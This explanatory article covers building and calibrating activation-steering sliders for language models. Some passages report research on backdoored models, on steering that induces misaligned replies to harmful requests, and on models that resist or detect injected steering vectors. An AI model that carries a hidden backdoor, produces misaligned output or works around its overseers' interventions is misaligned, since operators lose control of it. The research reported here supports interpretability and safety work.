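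The main appeal of SAE features is their labels. A builder who sees "long documents" among the selected features can delete it, which is much harder with 4,096 unlabeled numbers. But the selection can be too long to read. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested selections of 100 to 1,500 features on Gemma 2 2B. Labels can also mislead, as users of Goodfire's chat preview discovered. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers collected ten groups of three to five features with similar-looking descriptions, where only one feature in each group steered the model on a given prompt. For a question about the color of a sapphire, three features all seemed to be about blue until the researchers examined them more closely. An SAE may also have no feature for the trait.

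### Training a vector by gradient descent

The builder can also use an optimizer to find the vector. The optimizer starts with a random vector, adds it to the activations of the frozen model and measures how probable the desired replies become. It then adjusts the vector slightly to make them more probable, and repeats. RePS (reference-free preference steering), which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains on preferences between two replies to the same request, one with the concept and one without. It trains the vector to suppress the concept as well as strengthen it, which suits a slider that includes negative values.

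Training a vector optimizes the model's output directly, while difference in means only describes activations, so its effect on the output has to be tested afterward. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026, *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*) and Hewitt both judge trained vectors more effective. Trained vectors take more resources to make, and the steering strength complicates the training. Bao and colleagues report that fixing the strength at 1 fails to produce effective vectors. Wu and colleagues vary it during training, but someone then has to search for a good value for each finished vector, which takes hundreds of sample replies. Bao and colleagues avoid the search by training the strength along with the direction. This produces one tuned strength, which is enough for a "formal" preset, but a builder still won't know what happens at half that strength.

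Trained vectors can also combine in unexpected ways. Hewitt trained two vectors that each steer the model towards a different task, but adding them together steers it towards an unrelated third task. Hewitt deliberately trained them to do this, as with the four-task vector, but the result is a reason to test two sliders together before putting both in a product.

### How Auto Steer turns a sentence into edits

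Goodfire's Auto Steer, part of the Ember service, carried out most of this procedure for the user. *Mind the Coherence Gap*, which tested it in January 2025, describes the steps. The user typed a short description such as "be funny", and the tool generated examples that did and didn't fit it. It ran them through Goodfire's SAE to find the features that distinguished the two sets, then optimized a target value for each feature. The developer could then apply the resulting short list of feature numbers and values to the model. A related function, AutoConditional, chose the features for conditional steering in a similar way. In Goodfire's example, it picked five features from the word "pirates".

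The drawback of this convenience is that the user never sees the contrast pairs. If the funny examples are also longer or ruder, nothing alerts the user. One test result suggests that the tool sometimes found features for a topic instead of a style. When steered to "be more creative", Llama answered a request for a story about a magical forest with a string of words like "ideas", "creative" and "imagination". Too much steering strength may have contributed, but these are words for discussing creativity, and a creative story would rarely use them.

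The same test also had Llama 3.3 70B choose features by reading their labels. Llama was given the ten features in Goodfire's catalog closest to the description, and it chose three and set their strengths. On the larger of the two models tested, this beat Auto Steer on both behavior and coherence.

### Single neurons and single words

A builder may not need contrast pairs, because each neuron in a transformer already comes with a possible steering vector. Neurons are small units inside each layer that do much of the model's computation. When a neuron is active, it adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activity. Qwen3-8B has 442,368 of these vectors.

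In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap of the Anthropic Fellows Program tested whether these vectors are useful in open-weight models. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons using three kinds of evidence: the passages that activate a neuron most, an automatic description of it, and the words its vector promotes. As steering vectors, the chosen neurons changed behavior about as well as trained methods. As detectors of harmful text, they beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. The best detector of a trait therefore need not be the best way to steer it, which is a reason not to rely on probe weights for steering.

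The words a neuron promotes matter because the texts that activate it can be misleading. A companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automatic description doesn't mention the name. The post also reports that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer, which is encouraging for building a control that changes only one thing.

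However, most neurons will not make a useful slider. The *Neuron Persona Library* pushed every neuron in Qwen3-8B up and down, one at a time, and asked the model who it was. In about 4% of the 884,736 replies, the model said it was someone or something other than an AI, such as "a smallpox virus". The pushes were large, starting at 1.25 times the typical length of an activation, and the library used only one question, so the results show how much a single neuron can do under a hard push but are little evidence about gentle changes of tone.

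A vector can also be built from a few words related to the desired behavior. To do this, Makwana (2026), in *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space*, reversed a tool that translates activations into words. On Qwen3-1.7B, this worked well for writing in capitals but was brittle for behaviors that a few words can't capture. The method may suit a quick prototype, but a trait like tact, which shows mostly in what a reply leaves out, still needs examples.

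### Choosing a layer and testing on new prompts

All the methods that use pairs can produce a vector at every layer, so Qwen3-8B has 36 candidates for one trait. The builder can quickly shorten the list by scoring fresh examples along each vector, as in the test with the short formal note, and checking how far apart the two groups lie relative to their spread. Braun found that behaviors with better-separated groups were more reliably steerable, but that comparison was between behaviors, so it is only a rough guide to choosing layers. Near the end of the model, the groups may separate very well because the wording is almost settled, but few layers remain to turn the added vector into a well-formed sentence. The builder therefore has to steer at each layer still on the list and read the replies.

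The prompts used to choose the layer and strength can't also be used for the final test, because with 36 layers and several strengths to try, one combination will look good partly by luck. A careful builder splits the prompts into three sets: one for computing the vector, one for choosing the layer and strength, and one for the final test. The test set should differ from the set used to compute the vector in more than wording. If the vector was computed from customer emails, the test should include recipes, coding questions and long conversations, because users will use the slider on those too.

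Raters should judge formality without knowing the slider's position, and the builder should also measure reply length, accuracy and topic. Repeating the test with a random vector of the same magnitude helps too, since adding a large vector in almost any direction can make replies sound stiff. If the random vector raises the formality ratings as much as the real one does, the builder has to rework the pairs used to build the vector.

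## Setting how far a control can be turned

The steering equation doesn't limit α, so whoever offers a slider has to decide where it stops. If the limit is too low, users see no effect, and if it is too high, the answers become incoherent, as Goodfire found with its Ember demo. The functional range lies between these extremes.

### Why too much strength spoils the answer

An activation carries much more than the trait. It also holds what the model has worked out about the topic, the grammar and the user's question. Adding αv doesn't delete any of this, but in most current models each layer rescales the activation to a standard size before reading it. A large addition therefore shrinks everything else. The toy activation (1.0, 0.5, −0.2), steered along its second number and rescaled to length 1, shows the effect:

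| Strength α | Activation after steering | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.0, 0.5, −0.2) | (0.88, 0.44, −0.18) |
| 2 | (1.0, 2.5, −0.2) | (0.37, 0.93, −0.07) |
| 20 | (1.0, 20.5, −0.2) | (0.05, 1.00, −0.01) |

At a steering strength of 2, the next layer can still use information about the text, but at 20 it receives almost nothing except the steering vector. Errors also build up, because each token the model writes becomes part of its input for the next one.

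Coherence can drop abruptly as steering strength increases. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) added difference-in-means vectors to the first 16 layers of Qwen3.5-27B and tested it on 313 harmful requests. At strength 1, all 313 replies were coherent, but only one showed the misaligned behavior the vectors were meant to produce. At strength 3, 63 replies were coherent, and at strength 5 only four were. Steering 16 layers at once magnifies each increase in strength, so a vector added at a single layer would probably reduce coherence more gradually.

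Some vectors improve accuracy at moderate strengths and reduce it at higher ones. In *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026), a method meant to reduce reasoning errors raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B on commonsense and math questions over a broad range of strengths. Accuracy began to drop at 0.5, the highest strength tested. A tone vector doesn't improve accuracy, so as its strength increases, the model's accuracy is more likely to stay flat and then fall. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) analyzes the trade-off in a simplified transformer and notes that few theoretical results exist. Theory can't yet predict where the fall begins, so builders still have to find the limit by testing.

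### Finding the end stop

A builder who measures only how strongly the concept is expressed will set the limit on steering strength too high. *Steerable by Design* (2026) steered Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with difference-in-means vectors and used a language model to judge the replies. As strength increased from 0.2 to 0.4, the score for expressing the concept rose from 0.50 to 0.82, while a combined score for fluency and following instructions fell from 1.01 to 0.25. At strength 4, the combined score was 0.04, but the concept score was still rising because the judge detected concept-related words in text that no longer made sense.

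The builder therefore needs three measurements at each strength, on the same prompts each time. Raters or a judge model score the trait and, separately, the coherence of the reply. Questions with known answers, unrelated to the trait, give the accuracy. Here is an invented example for a formality vector, with the trait scored from 1 to 5:

| Strength α | Formality score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
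| 0 | 1.0 | 80% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 80% |
| 4 | 2.6 | 79% |
| 6 | 3.1 | 74% |
| 8 | 3.3 | 61% |

Suppose the company will accept a loss of at most two percentage points, so accuracy must stay at 78% or above. Strength 4 meets this limit and strength 6 doesn't, so the end stop goes at 4. If the replies are still coherent at 6, accuracy is the tighter limit. The company loses little formality by stopping at 4. The first four units of strength raise formality by 1.6 points and lower accuracy by one point, while the next two raise formality by only 0.5 and lower accuracy by five.

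A straight line between the results at strengths 4 and 6 crosses 78% accuracy at 4.4, but the real curve may drop sooner, so the builder should test 4.4 before allowing it. The test also needs enough questions, because the standard error of an 80% accuracy is about 1.8 points with 500 questions, nearly as large as the permitted loss, and about 0.6 with 5,000. Comparing answers to the same questions at each strength reduces the noise further.

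How much loss to accept depends on the product, and published rules can be lenient. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues, 2026) allows perplexity to rise by up to 50% and F1, a measure of answer quality, to fall by up to 25%. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, and broken text usually scores high. The paper also sets a minimum strength, which is the smallest that shifts the trait by a statistically significant amount. Without it, the first few positions of a slider may have no noticeable effect.

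### From strengths to a scale of −100 to 100

Users shouldn't have to know that the end stop is 4. On a scale like the one Bo and colleagues used for their luxury-to-budget control, the conversion for a slider position x between 0 and 100 is

α = 4 · x / 100

Slider position 50 gives a strength of 2, and position 100 gives 4. In the invented example, formality rises by 0.8 as strength goes from 0 to 2 and by another 0.8 from 2 to 4, so equal steps on the slider produce equal steps in formality. If the measured trait score doesn't rise evenly with strength, the builder can space the positions evenly by score instead and look up the strength that produces each score.

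The negative side has to be tested separately. If casual replies lose accuracy sooner and the limit there is −3, then positions below zero use α = 3 · x / 100, and position −50 gives −1.5. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) found a similar asymmetry when steering a model's prose between calm and storm. It was easy to make a calm passage stormy but harder to calm a stormy one. Across the 224 combinations of layer and strength the paper tested, steering the middle layers at fairly high strengths gave the most control but also made the prose less coherent.

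The unit the builder uses for strength in these tests affects how well the limit carries over to another layer. The *Typhoon* experiment measured strength as a share of the average activation length at each layer, from 0.05 to 0.5. If activations at a layer have an average length of 50, a relative strength of 0.1 adds a vector of length 5. Other methods rotate the activation instead of adding to it. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) compares methods on a common scale of angles from 0°, exactly along the steering direction, to 180°, exactly against it. Unlike α, an angle has a fixed range, but the answers may deteriorate long before a rotation reaches either end, so this scale needs calibrating too.

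### Anthropic's 2024 study of steering and social bias

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) gave the first detailed account of a functional range in a commercial model. Five months after Golden Gate Claude, Anthropic wanted to know whether steering with features could reduce social bias without making the model less capable. It steered Claude 3 Sonnet with each of 29 features related to bias and political ideology, at factors from −20 to 20.

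Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed fairly stable between −5 and 5 and fell sharply beyond that. Results on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, were similar. Anthropic was surprised that all 29 features shared the same range. A shared range would save a provider a lot of work if it held for steering in general, but these features came from one SAE and covered related subjects. Bao and colleagues report that the best strength varies from one steering vector to the next.

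Some features did what their labels suggested. Turning "Multiple perspectives and balance" up to 5 lowered the model's age bias score by 17% and its disability bias score by 7% without reducing accuracy on the bias test. Others had unexpected effects. Moving "Gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views increased the model's choice of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while the feature for immigration changed it by only 3.9%.

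These side effects appeared inside the range where accuracy held, so an accuracy limit cannot detect them. A company that ships a formality slider should also measure the other traits it cares about at both ends of the slider, such as whether formal answers become more deferential or less willing to correct the user. Anthropic listed reasons to treat its numbers with care. It sampled only ten answers per question, so small changes are hard to separate from noise. It also steered the model during both the question and the answer, and relied on multiple-choice tests.

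### Damage that multiple-choice tests miss

A later paper, *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026), gives more reason to worry about that last limitation. It reports that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers. The team tried to switch off backdoors, hidden behaviors that a trigger sets off, by steering 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. No single push removed the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the model.

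The two kinds of test can give different results because a longer answer has more chances to go wrong. Suppose steering gives each new token a 1% chance of derailing the answer. A model that only has to write "B" succeeds 99% of the time, but one that writes 200 tokens of working finishes without a derailment only 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). Real models can recover from a bad token, so the true gap is usually smaller.

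Bao and colleagues measured both kinds of answer. They trained vectors that insert a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into replies, then gave the steered models a short multiple-choice test drawn from MMLU and a short set of math word problems that need a written solution.

| Model | Test | Unsteered | Steering every token | Steering four prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Multiple choice | 54.0% | 41.5% | 52.9% |
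| Gemma 2 2B | Written math | 79.0% | 10.7% | 50.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Multiple choice | 74.0% | 54.2% | 55.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Written math | 93.0% | 8.6% | 68.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Multiple choice | 74.0% | 41.1% | 58.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Written math | 97.0% | 6.6% | 78.2% |

Steering every token lowered Gemma 2 9B's accuracy by about 20 points on multiple choice and 84 on written math. The vectors forced an unrelated topic into the answer, so a mild tone control should reduce accuracy much less. Still, the builder of the formality slider would do well to base the accuracy column on written answers of the length users will ask for. Multiple-choice tests do detect some losses. In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), Goodfire's Auto Steer cut the smaller Llama model's accuracy on one such test from 64% to 46%.

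### Steering less of the model

The last column of the table comes from prompt-only steering, which Bao and colleagues developed to reduce this damage. Their method adds the vector to only the first two and last two tokens of the prompt. This can still affect the whole reply because the model stores what it computed for the prompt, and attention uses those stored results for every new token. However, the vector isn't added again as the model writes each step of a calculation.

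Across the three models and two ways of training the vectors, steering every token lowered scores on the math problems by 68 to 90 points, while steering only the prompt lowered them by 18 to 29. Even the smaller drop is far above the two-point limit in the invented example. Prompt-only steering also scored higher than steering every token for all three models on AxBench, a benchmark that rates both how well the concept appears and how good the reply is.

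Steering only four tokens requires a specially trained vector, because the directions that work best differ from those of ordinary steering vectors. Small models also tend to lose the effect over long prompts. On the math test, where prompts average about 1,000 tokens, Gemma 2 2B had an overall steering score of 0.36 out of 2 with four tokens steered and 0.66 with every token steered. The larger Qwen2.5-32B did better with four tokens, scoring 1.04 compared with 0.75. Moving a slider during a reply would also do nothing until the model next processes a prompt.

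Another approach is to change fewer numbers within each activation. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) picks the numbers that best distinguish examples with the trait from examples without it, and multiplies them instead of adding a constant. A multiplier of 1.4 turns 0.5 into 0.7, while a number near zero stays near zero. The size of the change therefore depends on the input, which it doesn't with a fixed vector, but the method has little effect where the model's own signal is almost absent.

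A company that trains its own model can prepare it for the control during initial training, an option that isn't open to developers who start from a finished model. *Steerable by Design* did this with Mancelle-3B, training it to respond to a concept signal. Between strengths 3 and 6, the model's concept score rose from 0.37 to 1.31, while its combined score for fluency and following instructions fell only from 1.30 to 1.19. Pythia's concept score rose much less, and it lost most of its fluency.

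### Adding only what is missing

A fixed α applies the same steering strength to every token, even when the text is already formal. Adaptive scaling measures how much of the trait is present and adds only the difference between that and a target level. Goodfire's chat preview did a version of this by clamping features to a set value.

*RAPTOR* (2026) uses a rule based on a linear probe. Let g be the probe's score for the current activation, w·h + b, and let g₀ be the score that corresponds to the target probability. If v points along w and has length 1, the smallest sufficient strength is

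α = max(0, (g₀ − g) / ‖w‖)

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The max means that the system adds nothing when the activation has already reached the target. Suppose the target is 90%, which corresponds to g₀ = 2.2, and ‖w‖ is 0.5:

| Probe score g before steering | Estimated probability of formal | Strength added |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 4 |
| 1.7 | 85% | 1 |
| 2.5 | 92% | 0 |

A fixed strength of 4 would have pushed the third token to 99% unnecessarily. The slider now sets the target instead of α, and the system calculates α for each token. The system still needs to cap α, because an activation with a score of −5 would require a strength of 14.4, well above the limit of 4 from the calibration example. The rule also shares a weakness with probes, since reaching 90% on the classifier doesn't guarantee that a reader will find the reply formal.

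Two other methods set the target differently or limit when steering applies. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) leaves an activation alone if it is already on the desired side of the probe's boundary, and otherwise moves it to a target based on the average and standard deviation of the good examples. If formal examples average 3.0 along the steering direction with a standard deviation of 0.5, a setting of 1 aims for 3.5. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) adds a gate that weakens steering as a prompt becomes less like the examples used to build the direction, and switches it off for the least similar ones. A formality control built from emails might then have no effect on a request for code. That protects the code, but a user who doesn't know about the gate may think the slider is broken.

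### Several sliders at once

Two controls that work well alone can fail together, partly because their directions overlap. Suppose the vector for warmth is (1, 0), the vector for enthusiasm is (0.6, 0.8), and each has an end stop of 4. With both sliders at 100, the system adds

4 · (1, 0) + 4 · (0.6, 0.8) = (6.4, 3.2)

The activation has now moved 6.4 along the warmth direction, 60% beyond the limit that the builder found when testing warmth alone.

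Order also matters when the vectors act at different layers. The builder computed the enthusiasm vector from unsteered activations, but once the warmth slider has changed an earlier layer, the enthusiasm vector is added to activations unlike any it was computed from. Its direction may no longer separate enthusiastic replies from flat ones.

At the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Hoppe and colleagues presented a method that retrains for this situation. They built sliders for the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They get the first trait's vector from a linear probe in the usual way. For the second trait, they record activations both without steering and with the first vector added at random strengths, and train the second probe on the mixture. They train the third probe on activations shifted by the first two vectors,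 and continue this way for the remaining traits. This trains each new vector to work wherever the earlier sliders are set, and the resulting vectors overlap much less.

They then tried to make Llama 3 8B more extraverted, more neurotic and less agreeable at the same time. GPT-4 scored each trait from 1 to 5.

| Measure | Unsteered | Probes trained separately | Probes retrained in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
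| Extraversion (goal: higher) | 3.50 | 3.62 | 4.20 |
| Neuroticism (goal: higher) | 2.88 | 3.10 | 4.10 |
| Agreeableness (goal: lower) | 4.00 | 3.61 | 2.62 |
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 9.95 | 27.16 | 14.54 |
| F1 (higher is better) | 0.065 | 0.039 | 0.050 |

The separately trained probes barely changed the personality and nearly tripled the perplexity. Retraining the probes produced the intended profile with a much smaller increase in perplexity. The choice of layers also mattered. When the retrained probes were applied at random layers, perplexity was about the same, but extraversion fell to 3.30 instead of rising.

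The improvement came with a 46% rise in perplexity and a 23% fall in F1, just inside the limits of 50% and 25% that Hoppe and colleagues set for a single slider. They acknowledge that the safe strength for each trait shrinks as more traits become active. The maximum strengths found by testing each slider separately are therefore too high for a panel of five sliders.

The scores are also only narrow evidence that the model's behavior changed. GPT-4 judged short statements in which the model described itself, and Kocielnik and colleagues found that vectors which change a model's self-description may not change its actions. Some statements were no longer relevant to the question. When asked whether it had few artistic interests, the steered model called itself "a total diva" who had to be the star of the show. Accuracy stayed at 64% on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible ending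 to a passage, but this multiple-choice test could miss damage to longer answers.

Five sliders with five positions each have 3,125 combinations, too many to test thoroughly. A builder can start with the 32 combinations in which every slider is at one end or the other, since damage is most likely there, and add a random sample of the rest. Capping the length of the combined vector gives some protection in the combinations that weren't tested. In the example with warmth and enthusiasm, the sum has a length of 7.16, so a cap of 4 would scale both strengths down from 4 to about 2.2. However, turning up one slider would then weaken the other, and users would see an unexplained change unless the interface showed it.

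## Testing whether a control works on every request

Suppose a builder tests the formality slider on 100 prompts, and raters score the replies with and without steering. On 70 prompts formality rises by 1.5 points, on 10 it doesn't change, and on 20 it falls by 1.25. The average change is

(70 · 1.5 + 10 · 0 − 20 · 1.25) / 100 = +0.8

A second slider that raised every reply by exactly 0.8 would have the same average, so the two would look identical in a calibration table that lists one average per strength. Users could notice the difference, because with the first slider one reply in five is more casual than it would have been if the user had left the control alone. Someone who sends five requests has a 67% chance of getting at least one such reply.

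### How often steering goes backwards

Tan, Chanin and colleagues gave the first large account of this variation in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024). They built difference-in-means vectors for 40 sets of questions, mostly about a model's behavior and personality, and tested the vectors on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. Each question had two answers, one of which showed the target trait. The team recorded the gap between the two answers' scores at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line through the results. A positive slope means that increasing the strength produces more of the trait.

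For every behavior, the slope varied widely from question to question and was negative for some of them. On several sets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect for nearly half of the questions.

A vector with no systematic effect would push about half of the questions in each direction, so a control with a reversed share near one half is unreliable rather than consistently backwards. The share also includes very small reversals. If the gap between the two answers shrinks from 3.0 to 2.9, the question counts as reversed even though the model still gives the same answer, so users would notice fewer reversals than the raw share suggests.

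Part of the variation came from which letter marked the trait, which is irrelevant to the trait itself. Tan and colleagues had balanced their examples so that "A" and "B" each marked the trait half the time, but the models were still easier to steer towards one letter than the other, and the easier letter differed between behaviors. A formality slider doesn't involve answer letters, but it could have a similar bias. For instance, replies that open with a greeting might be easier to make formal than replies that open with a number.

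They also applied the vectors under instructions that weren't in the examples used to build them, such as a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) that encouraged or discouraged the behavior. Vectors that worked in the original setting mostly still worked, but less strongly on average. They carried over best where the unsteered model behaved much as it had in the original setting. A provider that builds one formality vector for many developers should expect this problem, because each developer will write a different system prompt.

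### Predicting failure from the contrast pairs

Braun looked for the cause in the activations used to compute the vectors. The thesis tested Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of the same kind, with 250 contrast pairs to compute each vector and 500 new questions to test it. Depending on the behavior, steering had the opposite of its intended effect on 3% to 50% of the questions. Averaged over all behaviors, this share varied only from 29% to 43% across the seven prompt formats, so the choice of behavior mattered much more than the wording of the pairs. Even for the six most steerable behaviors, the share was between 9.5% and 22.5%, depending on the format.

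Two checks made while building the vector predicted which behaviors would be unreliable to steer. One measures how closely the differences within pairs align in direction, and the other measures how well the two groups of examples separate. When the differences point in different directions, they partly cancel in the average, which makes the steering vector shorter. A typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviors and more than four times as long for the least steerable. If all the differences have the same length, these ratios correspond to average cosine similarities with the steering vector of about 0.5 and less than 0.25.

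The index for separation divides the gap between the groups' scores along the steering direction by their spread:

d′ = |average of formal scores − average of casual scores| / √(average of the two variances)

Two invented cases show why this matters. In both, the groups are two points apart. The last column assumes the scores follow a bell curve.

| Formal average | Casual average | Variance of each group | d′ | Casual examples on the formal side of the midpoint |
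|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 4 | 2% |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 1 | 31% |

In the second case, the model's position along the line is a poor indicator of whether a text is formal, so changing that position is less likely to change the style.

Both measurements had statistically significant rank correlations with the average effect and with the share of reversals. These correlations are unlikely to be due to chance, but their significance doesn't show how much of the variation the measurements explain. The measurements also rank whole behaviors, so they don't identify which requests will fail. Braun also cautions that the link may not be causal. Reliable steering and tidy activations could both result from the model having a single coherent direction for the behavior.

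The first measurement is useful for comparing traits whose contrast pairs have the same format, but misleading for comparing formats. When Braun added explicit instructions to the pairs, telling the model to show the trait or its opposite, the differences agreed much more closely, but steering was no more reliable. The shared instruction probably adds the same component to every difference.

A classifier's accuracy is an even weaker guide to steerability. A linear probe separated the examples with little overlap even for the least steerable behaviors. Probes can easily do this because each activation contains so many numbers.

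All of this evidence comes from testing one 2023 model on multiple-choice questions. In the workshop version of *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) expect the results to carry over to other methods that add a constant vector, but are unsure about methods that transform the activation in more complex ways.

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, predicts how well steering will work for a concept by applying the model's final readout table to the activations at an earlier layer and counting how often the correct next word already has the highest score. Across 24 concepts and five models, this count had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the effect of steering. Steering towards a continent, a concept with a high count, raised the target word's probability by 77 percentage points in Llama 8B.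 For odd and even numbers, where the count was close to zero, the change was typically below one point.

Counts from the small Qwen 1.5B also predicted steering effects in the larger Llama 8B, with a correlation of 0.85, so a builder could use less compute by screening ideas on a small model before testing them on a large one.

However, these concepts all had a single correct next word and two groups of answers in matching templates. When Billa compared more varied tasks, the correlation fell to 0.18 and was not statistically significant. Formality has no single correct next word, so someone building a formality control can't compute this count directly.

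Neither approach explains why steering the same trait works on one request and fails on the next. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, Gao (2026) proposes a geometry with a central axis and a perpendicular plane, in which only some sectors of the plane respond to steering. On this account, two requests can have the same position along the steering direction and still respond differently, because they differ in their coordinates in the plane, which the builder never examined.

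### Which traits and requests leave room for a slider

These tests all scored a single word or letter. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (*When is Your LLM Steerable?*, 2026) generated 1.4 million written replies from three models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, covering 150 concepts, 50 prompts and many steering strengths. A language model labeled each reply as too weak (the concept was missing), successful, or too strong (the reply no longer answered the prompt coherently). The team excluded cases where the unsteered reply already showed the concept, so steering got no credit for them.

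Between 11% and 23% of replies succeeded, depending on the model and method. These figures include strengths that were bound to fail, so a calibrated slider should do better. But the success rate was low at every strength, partly because each concept worked in a different range of strengths, and some of those ranges were narrow. Prompts also shifted the range, though less than concepts did. That is fairly good news for a company with one slider, because it can calibrate for its own concept but can't know the user's next prompt.

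Formatting was harder to steer than style. In Gemma 2 2B, steering with difference-in-means vectors worked in 12% of replies for surface features such as emoji or capitals, 30% for habits such as asking a clarifying question, and 27% for personas and topics. This makes an emoji control like the one in ChatGPT's menu a poor candidate for steering, at least in models this small.

Fan and colleagues also found that they could predict failures early in a reply. They compared the activations with and without steering over the first six tokens and trained a classifier to predict which of the three labels the finished reply would get. It scored about 0.8 for concepts in its training data and 0.72 for new ones, on a measure that averages over the labels and has a maximum of 1. They used it to find good steering strengths without generating every reply in full. A provider could in principle run the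 same check on live requests and restart a reply at another strength, but this would add a short delay and some predictions would be wrong. The classifier also has no label for a reply that moved in the wrong direction, and would at best label it "too weak".

### Whether the slider is smooth

A slider relies on the assumption that more strength gives more of the same trait, and a panel of sliders relies on their effects adding up. Hewitt traces both assumptions to the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that high-level concepts correspond to directions in a model's activations. In 2024, Chris Olah of Anthropic described these assumptions as "intensity as scaling" and "composition as addition". Hewitt's experiments of November 2026 produced one counterexample to each assumption.

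In one experiment, a vector steers towards a different task at each of four strengths, so a user dragging a slider for its strength from end to end would pass through four unrelated behaviors. In another, the sum of two vectors steers towards an unrelated third task. Both experiments used common language models and ordinary steering goals.

Hewitt anticipates the objection that nobody would ship these vectors because they were optimized to misbehave, but sees no reason to call difference-in-means or SAE vectors more natural. An average of activations in thousands of dimensions is also an odd object. Anyone who thinks naturalness matters can try to define it in a way that excludes the counterexamples.

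This reply supports the point about the hypothesis better than it would support a prediction about products, because it doesn't establish how often an ordinary vector behaves this way. Hewitt also accepts that some directions may be truly linear. The responses that Fan and colleagues collected are closer to the ordinary case. Averaged over concepts and prompts, the share of responses without the intended concept fell steadily as steering strength rose, while the share of incoherent responses rose steadily. If many vectors had switched to a different coherent behavior as strength increased, the share without the intended concept should have gone back up. The average could still hide exceptions among individual concepts.

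The counterexample matters most for vectors trained at a single strength, because the training doesn't constrain their effect at other strengths. A slider that uses such a vector might raise formality as intended at positions 50 and 100 but do something else at 75. Testing only the ends and the middle would miss this. If the product offers five fixed positions instead of a continuous scale, the builder can test all of them. The builder should check single requests as well as averages, because the average can rise at every position even if one request's formality scores are 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, with a drop at the fourth position.

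### Models that resist or notice steering

Some failures may come from the model correcting itself. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday things while steering them with unrelated SAE features. In one case, they asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate a probability while steering it with a feature for body positions. It began by discussing standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability, although the steering was still on. Its second attempt was much better but included an irrelevant law of optics.

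Llama 3.3 70B recovered in this way in 3.8% of about 4,900 replies, and the four smaller models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, did so in less than 1%. Without steering, no model restarted an answer in 7,892 trials. The effect also occurred with vectors made from contrasting examples instead of SAE features, at a rate of 3.6%. An instruction to stop and get back on track after going off topic raised the rate to 14.8%, so a developer who puts a similar instruction in the system prompt could accidentally weaken a steering control.

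Much of the recovery seems to come from the model reading the text so far. An unsteered model given the opening of an off-topic answer corrected itself more often than the steered model did, and about 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about half of the steered model's.

For a tone slider, 3.8% probably overestimates how often the model would restart its answer. The features in that test pushed the model off the subject, which gave it an obvious mistake to correct, whereas a formal answer to a question about probability is still on topic. However, McKenzie and colleagues counted only replies in which the model announced its restart, so they would have missed cases where it drifted back to its usual tone without saying so.

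It is unclear whether resistance to steering grows with model size, because the 70-billion-parameter model also differs from the others in architecture and training. The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* predicts that steering with single vectors will soon fail on stronger models. Its argument rests on an analogy with intrusive thoughts, which people find unpleasant but generally don't act on. Measurements on small models, if anything, suggest the opposite. In the Pythia family, Billa found that the number of steerable concepts rose from 5 to 9 out of 23 between 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, with no further gain after 2.8 billion. Goodfire's demonstration with the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 showed that steering can at least make a very large model use slang, but it didn't show how often steering fails.

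A model's ability to notice a vector is separate from its ability to resist it. *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) added concept vectors to seven open models of up to 70 billion parameters and asked them whether anything had been injected. Before special training, the models reported between 0% and 8% of the vectors. After training, the best model reported 95.5% and raised no false alarms. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) also found no false alarms in open models, with moderate detection rates, and concluded that ordinary prompting brings out only part of their ability to detect vectors.

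The models that Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained to detect steering were not protected from it. Vectors that pushed towards a wrong answer to a factual question succeeded 40% of the time in the trained Gemma 2 9B and 14% in the original. At high strengths the original models often wrote nonsense, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. A provider therefore has little reason to fear that a model will ignore the slider because it detects the steering. The model is more likely to comment on its own strange wording, which the builder can check for by searching test replies for phrases such as "wait" and "that's not right".

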